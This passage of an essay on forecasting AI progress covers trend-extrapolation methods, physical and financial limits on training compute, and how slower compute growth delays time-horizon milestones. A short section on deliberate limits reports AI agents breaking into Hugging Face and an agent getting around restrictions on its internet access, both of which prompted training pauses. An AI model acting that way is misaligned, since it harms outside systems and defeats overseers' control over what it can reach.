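This is much better evidence about technology trends than a collection of famous misses, but it probably understates how often the trends stall. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. Some of those may never have improved. But a technology that improved for ten years and then got worse could also have been dropped, and a forecaster in its tenth year could not have known to exclude it. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results don't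 depend much on which data they include. They also chose records mainly for their availability, and people may be more likely to keep records of technologies that succeed.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock, or deviation from the average rate of improvement, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times that rate, both on a logarithmic scale. Costs that fell by 10% a year had shocks of about 10%, while the cost of DNA sequencing, which halved roughly every ten months, had shocks almost as large as its average yearly improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no theory that predicted this relationship. For AI, where the trends are faster still, the relationship suggests that the range around any extrapolation should be very wide.

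Knowing one cause of a trend may improve a forecast less than one would expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolating costs over time with forecasting them from cumulative production, which many economists consider a cause of falling costs. The forecasts based on production were only slightly better, and the two methods' errors were mostly similar in size and direction.

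### The damped trend

The damped trend assumes that growth fades gradually. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, forecast the value h periods ahead as

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

The level and trend are running estimates that give more weight to recent data, and φ is usually between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If it is 0, the forecast is flat from the start. At 0.9, growth in the first period is 90% of the current trend, then 81%, then 73%, and the forecast approaches a ceiling at

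level + trend × φ/(1 − φ)

which is nine periods of growth at the current pace.

They tested the method on the 1,001 series of the first M competition, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had compared forecasting methods on held-out data. The series covered company and industry sales, national economies and populations. Straight-line methods had typically overshot at long horizons. Damping cut the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. The improvement was small one period ahead, from 8.7% to 8.3%, but larger eighteen periods ahead, from 24.8% to 21.7%. The median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so much of the gain came from avoiding very large misses.

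The organisers of the later M3 and M4 competitions used the damped trend as one of the benchmarks for newer methods. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* reports that the method has performed well in numerous studies and that a 2006 review of forecasting research recommended it as well established.

Most of this evidence comes from data unlike an AI trend. In a sample of 111 of the series, Gardner and McKenzie's program chose a φ below 1 for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were erratic. Most yearly series had strong trends. The program damped only about 20% of those, and it was about as accurate as a straight line on yearly data. Time horizons look more like the yearly series, so the competition is weak evidence for damping them.

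A rival system in the competition damped the trend in every series. Its typical error was small, but some of its errors were enormous because its forecasts were far too low for series that kept growing strongly.

Gardner originally wanted to stop forecasters from overestimating demand for repair parts, which leads to excess stock. That demand rarely doubles twice a year, as some AI trends do. The original method damps a linear trend in ordinary units, and its inventors thought an exponential trend was probably dangerous in an automatic system. Forecasters applying the method to AI will normally damp the trend in the logarithm instead, which can still produce enormous growth before the forecast levels off.

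Forecasters also can't simply copy the damping factor φ from a business study. A value of 0.9 per month is equivalent to only 0.28 per year, which would end nearly all growth within two or three years.

### Five years from a 12-hour horizon

The three defaults are easiest to compare on one series. METR's time horizons doubled roughly 14 times in the seven years to February 2026, or twice a year. Five more years at that pace would give ten more doublings and a horizon of about 12,300 hours in February 2031, which is about six years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

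The table's Lindy figures are based on the assumptions that the trend is seven years old and that it stalls completely when it ends. The random-walk figures use Farmer and Lafond's relation between how fast a technology improves and how noisy its progress is, which suggests yearly shocks of about 1.5 doublings. This extrapolates beyond their data, because no technology in their sample improved as fast as time horizons have. The low and high figures for these two defaults are the 10th and 90th percentiles of outcomes. The damped-trend figures use yearly φ values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

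| Default | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule | 35 h | 12,300 h | 12,300 h |
| Random walk with drift | 250 h | 12,300 h | 600,000 h |
| Damped trend | 500 h | 2,000 h | 12,300 h |

The Lindy rule produces the lowest low-end forecast because it gives a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months. Its forecasts can't exceed the current trend, since the only change this version allows is a stall. Dating the trend from early 2024 instead, while keeping growth at two doublings a year, lowers the middle forecast from 12,300 hours to 384.

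The random walk has by far the widest range, from about six weeks of work to 300 years. Allowing for correlated shocks, as the hindcasts suggest one should, widens it to between 80 and 1.9 million hours. The range is this wide because the method assumes that AI is about as erratic for its speed as other technologies were. The random walk is weakest on early stalls, giving only a 2% chance of less than one doubling in five years (6% with correlated shocks), compared with 7% under the Lindy rule.

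The method doesn't assign probabilities to the values of φ, so the damped trend's figures are not a probability range. Fitting φ to METR's data would do little to show which values are likely. The trend has recently sped up, so the best fit would probably be close to 1 and give almost the same forecast as the straight line.

Of the three, the random walk is the best tested on technology, so its range is the most sensible starting point for a five-year forecast. That range needs some extra probability of an early stall, and the Lindy rule gives a rough upper estimate for it. A damped trend belongs in the forecast only when there is separate evidence that growth is slowing.

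### When a causal model should take over

Forecasters should replace the Lindy rule first. Caves recommends it only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and for AI several are easy to find, such as the time needed to build a data centre or the number of years of growth a company's budget allows. Even a crude estimate based on one of these is likely to be better than one based on the age of the trend. Records of how long similar trends lasted should also replace the rule if they cover enough trends.

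There is more reason to keep a random walk as the default, because it has held up in thousands of hindcasts and the comparison with production shows that a plausible cause can add very little. A causal model should replace it if that model has forecast unseen data more accurately, or if an important input is about to depart from its past pattern. While production grows steadily, it provides nearly the same information as the date. But a factory closure changes production immediately, and a forecast based only on the date would not reflect that. Such a forecast for AI would likewise not reflect a clear slowdown in compute growth.

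In a damped trend, a causal model can replace φ. A forecaster who has good reason to expect compute growth to halve by 2029 can work out the effect on capability growth in each year, instead of assuming that capability growth fades by a fixed fraction.

Causal models usually cover only some of the ways a trend can end, as the affordability calculations of 2018 did. A forecaster should therefore keep some probability for other causes, without counting the modeled ones twice. Suppose a model of electricity supply gives a 15% chance of a stall within two years, and the forecaster allows 3% for everything else. If the two are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.97, or about 18%. Using Alexander's 22% in place of the 3% would give 34%, which is too high because his figure already covers every cause, including electricity, and every change in the trend's shape.

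## Finding the limits on compute growth

Training compute is one of the easier parts of AI to model causally, because companies have to pay for it, build it and wait for it. A forecaster can split it into factors, estimate how fast each one grows and ask when each must slow. From the buyer's side,

training compute = spending on chips × performance per dollar × length of the run

where performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. From the supplier's side,

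training compute = world stock of AI computing power × share given to one run × length of the run

Both versions leave out how fully a run uses its chips, which has improved only slowly. Growth rates multiply just as the factors do. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. The product is about 3.6, a little below the 4.2 measured directly, because each factor is known for a different set of models. On a log scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

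Each factor has a different limit. Spending can grow until investors are unwilling, or the economy is unable, to supply more. Performance per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year and is probably the steadiest factor. Training runs have an economically optimal length. The share of the world's chips used for one run can't exceed 100%, and in practice it will stop well short of that because companies compete for chips and need many of them to serve customers.

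A single training run could still use a much larger share of the world's AI compute. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was operating. If runs stop getting longer and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer that wants its largest run to keep growing 4.8-fold a year must almost double this share every year. The share would reach a quarter of the world's stock after about three and a half years. A limit on one factor, such as run length, can therefore take years to slow the growth of the largest runs' total compute.

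### Four physical limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether training compute could technically keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That pace would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, based on the performance of Nvidia's H100, and data in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

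| Input | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum time per training step | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. If runs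 don't get longer, the same calculation gives about 17 GW, which is more than any single campus in the table could supply.

To estimate how much power a developer could get, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have 90 GW by 2030 and that non-AI uses would take 60 GW. It assumed that the best-resourced company would get a third of the remaining 30 GW and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 GW. The wide range in the table comes from uncertainty about all these numbers.

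The main constraints on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Making the processors was less of a constraint because AI chips used only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

The data limit depends on how developers use larger datasets. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Under the usual scaling rule, a model trained on 30 times as much data should also have 30 times as many parameters, so it needs 900 times the compute. Text alone would therefore support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images, video and audio raise the limit, and text written by AI models might raise it further.

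Latency matters because each training step must finish before the next begins. Developers can process more text in each step, but the returns diminish beyond some size. For data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, each step would need at least 110 milliseconds of communication, which allows about 240 million steps in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per step, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance alone is not much of an obstacle this decade.

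Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that power would be the first limit on larger runs. It left open whether anyone would pay for a run of that size.

### What has changed since 2024

The power estimate now looks too cautious. A third of 30 GW would have given the best-resourced company 10 GW in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that forecast is right, OpenAI will reach the 2030 figure three years early. Single sites have grown quickly too. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic had about 1.1 GW by July 2026, already within the range estimated for a campus in 2030.

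Later evidence supports the diagnosis of the chip shortage. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, though output still grew rapidly. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in autumn 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected the same total by December 2027.

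The starting point has also moved. From Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, growth of 3.3 times a year is enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by July 2030. Compute could therefore reach the figure in the 2024 analysis, which people cite as evidence that scaling can continue until 2030, even if growth slowed considerably from its recent pace of about 5 times a year.

### The best length for a training run

A developer that starts a very long run commits itself to the chips and algorithms of the starting date. A rival that starts later, with better ones, can finish at the same time with a better model. Suppose the release date is fixed and the run lasts L years. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful result is proportional to

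L × e^(−gL)

A longer training run gets more computing time but misses more of the progress in algorithms and hardware made after it starts. The best length in years is L = 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic progress and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies by 3 each year and hardware price-performance by 1.35, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that rate they would reach the best length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

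Results change little around the nine-month optimum. By the same formula, a run of six or twelve months achieves about 94% of the best result, so developers have little reason to go from six months to nine. Edelman, in her podcast with Sevilla, considers three to six months reasonable. If she is right, compute growth from longer runs may already have ended.

Compute would grow more slowly if training runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts recent growth at 4.8 times a year. Dividing by 1.4, the yearly growth factor from longer runs, leaves 3.4 and lengthens the doubling time from 5.3 months to 6.8. A direct estimate that assumes every model trained for exactly one year gives 3.2 times, with an interval from 2.3 to 4.3. The page also attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, but on a log scale 1.4 is only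 about a fifth of 4.8. The third fits the older estimate of 1.53 since 2018. Forecasters should probably use 2.5 to 3.4 for growth without longer runs, since Edelman's estimate was 2.5 to 3.

Developers can compensate for the limit on training run length by using more chips at once. Slower progress also raises the limit. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length for a training run would be about twelve months.

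### Lead times and the trillion-dollar cluster

Larger expansions of compute take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth. A data centre costing around $3 billion takes one or two years, and the largest ones, with their own power plants, take two or three. At about $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer build times also delay the stages that follow.

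Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much, and

log(67) / log(2.2) = 5.3 years

so direct extrapolation reaches it in late 2030. With lead times, Epoch AI expects about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase isn't enough to produce that delay, because 67 is only 1.8 tenfold steps, which would give 2032. The delays have to accumulate. One way to reproduce the result is to treat growth as a series of 2.2-fold steps that each used to take a year, and to lengthen each step by the lead time added since the start. When the stock is ten times its original size, for example, the next step takes two years instead of one.

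| Value of compute | Direct extrapolation | With accumulating lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

By the last rows, growth has fallen from 2.2-fold to about 1.3-fold a year, which is a severe slowdown but not a stall. The result is sensitive to the assumed delay. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI says each tenfold increase might add eight months or only four, which would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to mid-2033 or early 2032, respectively.

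Companies can also shorten the wait. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects typically took a year or two. The argument applies to a company's total compute, so the largest training run could keep growing faster for another year or two if the company gave it a larger share.

So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Both companies mostly rent, though, so they have partly avoided waiting for new capacity by taking over what others had already built or ordered. They can't do this for long, because together they already used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they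 start from 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples annually, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity.

### Flat funding and scarce text

Nesov (2025) argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that money will run out first. He compares the leading training systems of 2022, 2024 and 2026, which range from 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their computing power rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion for the 2024 generation to $22–28 billion for the 2026 one. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers plausible only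 if AI has become a transformative commercial success.

Once the budget stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4 times a year. By his estimate, training systems will have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4 times a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes

log(2,000) / log(1.4) = 22.6 years

and so lasts until about 2050. This is a good illustration of how much of the recent growth depends on spending. A constant budget of $140 billion per system would be enormous by any past standard, yet the doubling time would lengthen from about seven months to two years.

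One commenter on the essay thinks growth would settle at about 1.56 times a year, because chip production would keep expanding after the first surge of investment. That would shorten the wait to 17 years. Another expects chipmakers' profit margins to shrink, which would make systems cheaper. Nesov replies that removing all avoidable margin would cut the cost by perhaps 60%, a one-time gain worth less than three years. Growth still slows under both objections, so the dispute is mostly about how much it slows.

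His second argument concerns text. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They need less compute for a given quality but more data. At the sparsity of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses about one parameter in 32, Nesov suggests that 240 tokens per active parameter might be optimal. Training compute is roughly six times the active parameters times the tokens, so

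tokens needed = √(40 × training compute)

A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets disclosed when he wrote had 36–40 trillion. Experiments suggest that developers can repeat text about five times with little loss and up to fifteen times with some benefit. Reaching 1,400 trillion would take about fourteen passes over 100 trillion good tokens.

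Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens, in which case the same run would need fewer than three passes. The number of passes needed depends heavily on how much of the web is worth training on, which neither estimate establishes. If text runs short, developers can still use compute to train on video, or for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material. Nesov doubts that such training adds as much capability, but that is a separate question from whether compute keeps growing.

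### Money and shortages in 2026

Investment has so far followed the path that Nesov considered borderline. The Next Web (2026) reports, from figures compiled by Reuters, that Wall Street's forecast for 2026 AI capital spending rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Anthropic's annualised revenue also rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, which is some evidence of the commercial success his exception depends on.

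But the largest builders can no longer pay for this from their earnings. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that this had already begun in the second. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning to debt, new equity and leasing.

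Companies this profitable can raise outside money without being in distress, but their further growth then depends on lenders and shareholders agreeing to fund it. If spending and cash flow stay on their current trends after crossing in the third quarter of 2026, spending will be 1.9 times cash flow two years later. Outside money would then cover almost half of spending, even if the companies paid no dividends and bought back no shares. With spending of about $730 billion in 2026, the companies would need nearly $1 trillion of outside money in 2028. A forecaster who extends compute growth to 2028 is also forecasting that lenders and shareholders will provide that money.

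Growth at the labs' own pace would cost even more. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have used up their headroom, total capital spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Supply is also tight. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, notes that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He suspects that most data centre projects are delayed by shortages of power, chips, memory or construction workers, and expects relief when new factories open in 2028. This is one developer's judgment, but other evidence also suggests a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on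 expansion in 2026 and customers still wanted more. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

Training also competes for chips with serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies suggest demand is growing about tenfold. If companies earn more by using chips to serve customers than those chips would be worth for further experiments, they will be reluctant to give training a larger share.

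None of this had produced a stall by late 2026. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. High prices and shortages are expected when demand grows faster than supply, even if supply is still growing quickly.

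### The missing estimates for 2026

Training compute, the quantity that most forecasts extend, has become hard to observe. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was still that of Grok 4, released a year earlier. Leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025.

Starting from Grok 4, growth of 4.8 times a year implies about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest model of December 2026, 3.4 times implies 2.8 × 10²⁷, and 2.5 times implies 1.8 × 10²⁷. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 2.5, which is about the error that OpenAI allowed for in its individual estimates in 2018. So even if someone obtained an estimate for that model, a slowdown that began in mid-2025 could go undetected for another year.

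Until such estimates exist, the best substitutes are chip sales, companies' compute spending and the size of data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. That is close to the rate expected if training runs do not get longer. But these measures give only an upper limit on training compute, because a company may use a large site mostly for experiments or to serve customers.

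### Deliberate limits

Companies and governments can also stop training even when money, chips and power are available. Developers provided examples of this in 2026. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The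 company said it would resume training only with additional safeguards.

The August pause ended within weeks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that at least evaluation and tool use have resumed. The release doesn't show when training restarted or whether all of it did.

Short pauses have little effect on a long forecast. With compute doubling every 5.3 months, a two-week delay leaves the largest run about 6% below trend, and a six-month delay leaves it at a little under half of trend. Chips keep arriving during a pause, and if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it is almost 60% larger after six months, so a developer can make up part of the shortfall with a bigger run. The effect lasts much longer if the pause leads companies to cancel data centre orders, because they then face the full lead times again.

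More money or better chips could not get around a permanent cap on the size of training runs. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman agreed. The firm commitment Anthropic and OpenAI both made was to embed outside evaluators, which doesn't limit compute.

A forecast needs a separate probability for deliberate limits, such as companies choosing to pause, because they don't follow from the other factors. Faster progress uses up power and money sooner, and it may also produce the incidents that lead companies to pause. A forecaster who treats the chance of a pause as independent of model capability will probably underestimate it in scenarios with the fastest progress.

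### Putting dates on the limits

Only the tightest limits matter at any time, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply all of these slowdowns together. Suppose the largest run grows 4.8-fold a year from Grok 4 until mid-2027, then 3.4-fold a year once runs stop getting longer, and 1.4-fold a year from mid-2029, when spending levels off. It reaches 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030, almost exactly the figure Epoch AI gave in 2024. Steady 4.8-fold growth would have produced 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then, seven times as much, and the gap would widen to a factor of 80 by mid-2032.

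The dates for power, chips and latency in the table below are roughly when training runs would enter and leave Epoch AI's range for 2030 if their compute grew 3.4- to 4.8-fold a year from Grok 4's level.

| Limit | Likely dates | Effect on compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Length of runs | 2025–2029, centred on 2027 | Slows it from 4.8-fold a year to 2.5–3.4-fold |
| Lead times | Gradual, strongest after 2028 | Slows growth in a company's stock from 2.2-fold towards 1.3-fold |
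| Labs' share of world compute | 2028–2030 | Slows labs to the industry's pace, recently 2.5- to 3-fold |
| Funding | 2027–2030 | Slows it to about 1.4-fold if spending levels off; could stop it if spending falls |
| Power | Late 2027–2032 | Slows it; can stop expansion at a single site |
| Packaging and memory | Shortages now, perhaps easing in 2028; limit on runs late 2028–2033 | Slows it |
| Natural text | 2028–2030 | Slows text-based training; compute can go to other uses |
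| Latency | 2031–2035 | Stops growth in single runs unless network or training methods improve |
| Deliberate pause or cap | Any time | Stops it while in force |

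## Turning slower compute growth into slower capability growth

A capability forecast has to account for when compute growth might slow and for developers finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Whitfill and colleagues do this with a small model in which the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so if compute grows at half the rate, time horizons do too.

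### Why horizon growth follows compute growth

Besides the time horizon, Y, the model has three quantities: the compute used for training (C), the compute used for experiments (E), and algorithmic efficiency (A), the factor by which better methods multiply the effect of training compute. The horizon depends only on A × C. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if the relationship is a power law:

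Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling A × C lengthens the horizon by 37%. On a log scale the growth rates of A and C simply add, which gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

The next step concerns where better algorithms come from. In the model, researchers find them by running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out:

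growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ is how much extra experiments help and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, A settles at the pace where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. If A grew more slowly than that, the fraction would rise and speed it up, and if it grew faster, the fraction would fall and slow it down. So

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

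If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, R, then C and E both grow at the same rate as R, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

The factors multiplying compute growth are constant, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. If λ/β is 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, horizons grow at about 0.9 times the rate of compute.

The formula gives the rate at which growth eventually settles. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment at a matter of months while compute is growing fast. If it is six months and all compute growth then stops, their equations imply that algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly, and capability would nearly stall. The horizon would rise about 2.3-fold over the next five years, compared with almost 400-fold if it doubled every seven months.

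### The check on Llama and Qwen

Outsiders can test the power law. If algorithms stay the same, a chart of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of these models' horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed for different starting levels between families, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

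The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the biggest had too little data for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to predict text equally well raised R² to 0.949. A curve that bends slightly downwards fit better still, with an R² of 0.972, but it has an extra parameter.

The evidence comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. The check also covers only the link from training compute to horizon. The link from experimental compute to better algorithms, which makes the slowdown proportional, is an assumption. Their estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year has a 95% interval from about 2 to 37, so it is little help in identifying what drives that growth.

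### Why distant milestones slip most

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% success, but only about two years for a one-week horizon at 50% success.

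The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the progress that comes after it. If growth drops to a fraction f of its old rate at date s, a milestone that was due at a later date T arrives at

s + (T − s)/f

Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone due in 2027 still arrives on time. One due at the start of 2029 arrives two years late, in 2031, and one due at the start of 2031 arrives six years late, in 2037.

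Requiring a higher success rate has the same effect as requiring a longer task. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length later. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, requiring 80% adds a delay of about a year on the long-run trend and a few months on the faster recent one. Once growth has fallen to a third of the long-run rate, the one-year delay becomes three years.

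Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curve that bends downwards, the one-week horizon came seven years late instead of two. They therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling and an upper bound if returns are rising.

### One month of work, recalculated

The 2025 forecast needs a new starting point, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and a newer compute path. The conversion is

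future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

with growth measured in logarithms. A seven-month doubling time is 3.3-fold growth a year, and OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.08. For future compute, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose research compute keeps that pace until spending levels off, and then grows 1.4-fold a year as chips improve. The horizon doubles every 6.4 months at first and every 23 months afterwards.

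| Horizon at 50% success | No slowdown | Spending flat from mid-2029 | Spending flat from mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | Early 2028 | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 | 2036 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Late 2031 | Late 2037 | 2043 |

If spending holds up until 2029, the one-month horizon arrives about five years before the 2033 date in the original forecast. Without a slowdown, the newer starting point makes it arrive only about a year earlier, but that year is enough for it to arrive before the slowdown begins.

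The dates are rough because the measured horizon for Opus 4.6 could easily be off by a factor of two. Halving the starting horizon would add about six months on the fast stretch and nearly two years on the slow one. The number of horizon doublings per doubling of compute matters even more. If horizons double every four months with the same tripling of compute, that ratio is 1.9 instead of 1.08, and the one-year horizon arrives in spring 2028, too early for a slowdown in 2029 to affect it. The forecast therefore depends on why horizons started growing faster.

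### Did compute speed up too?

If the model is right, horizons can grow faster only if compute also grows faster. METR notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original study. At a ratio of 1.08, research compute would have had to grow about ninefold a year to produce that growth.

No estimate shows compute growth speeding up by nearly enough to explain the faster growth in time horizons. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues collected, OpenAI's research compute stayed near its old trend through 2025. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed after 2023. Spending grew faster in 2026, when OpenAI's tripled and Anthropic's quadrupled. With cheaper chips, that buys roughly four to six times as much compute, although much of it is used to serve customers. Time horizons had already been growing faster for about two years before this increase in spending.

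So the model doesn't explain the largest change in the trend it is meant to forecast. It probably misses a change in how developers used their compute. They used so little for reinforcement learning at first that they could multiply that amount many times over while barely changing their total compute.

Daniel Kokotajlo favours this explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which comes from the group behind *AI 2027*. He expected growth to slow towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute. If he is right, the speed-up was a one-off gain. Two years of doubling every four months instead of every seven put horizons 2.6 doublings ahead of the old trend, or 18 months at the old pace. Later milestones would come 18 months sooner, but a compute slowdown would still delay them.

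### Ord on the cost of recent gains

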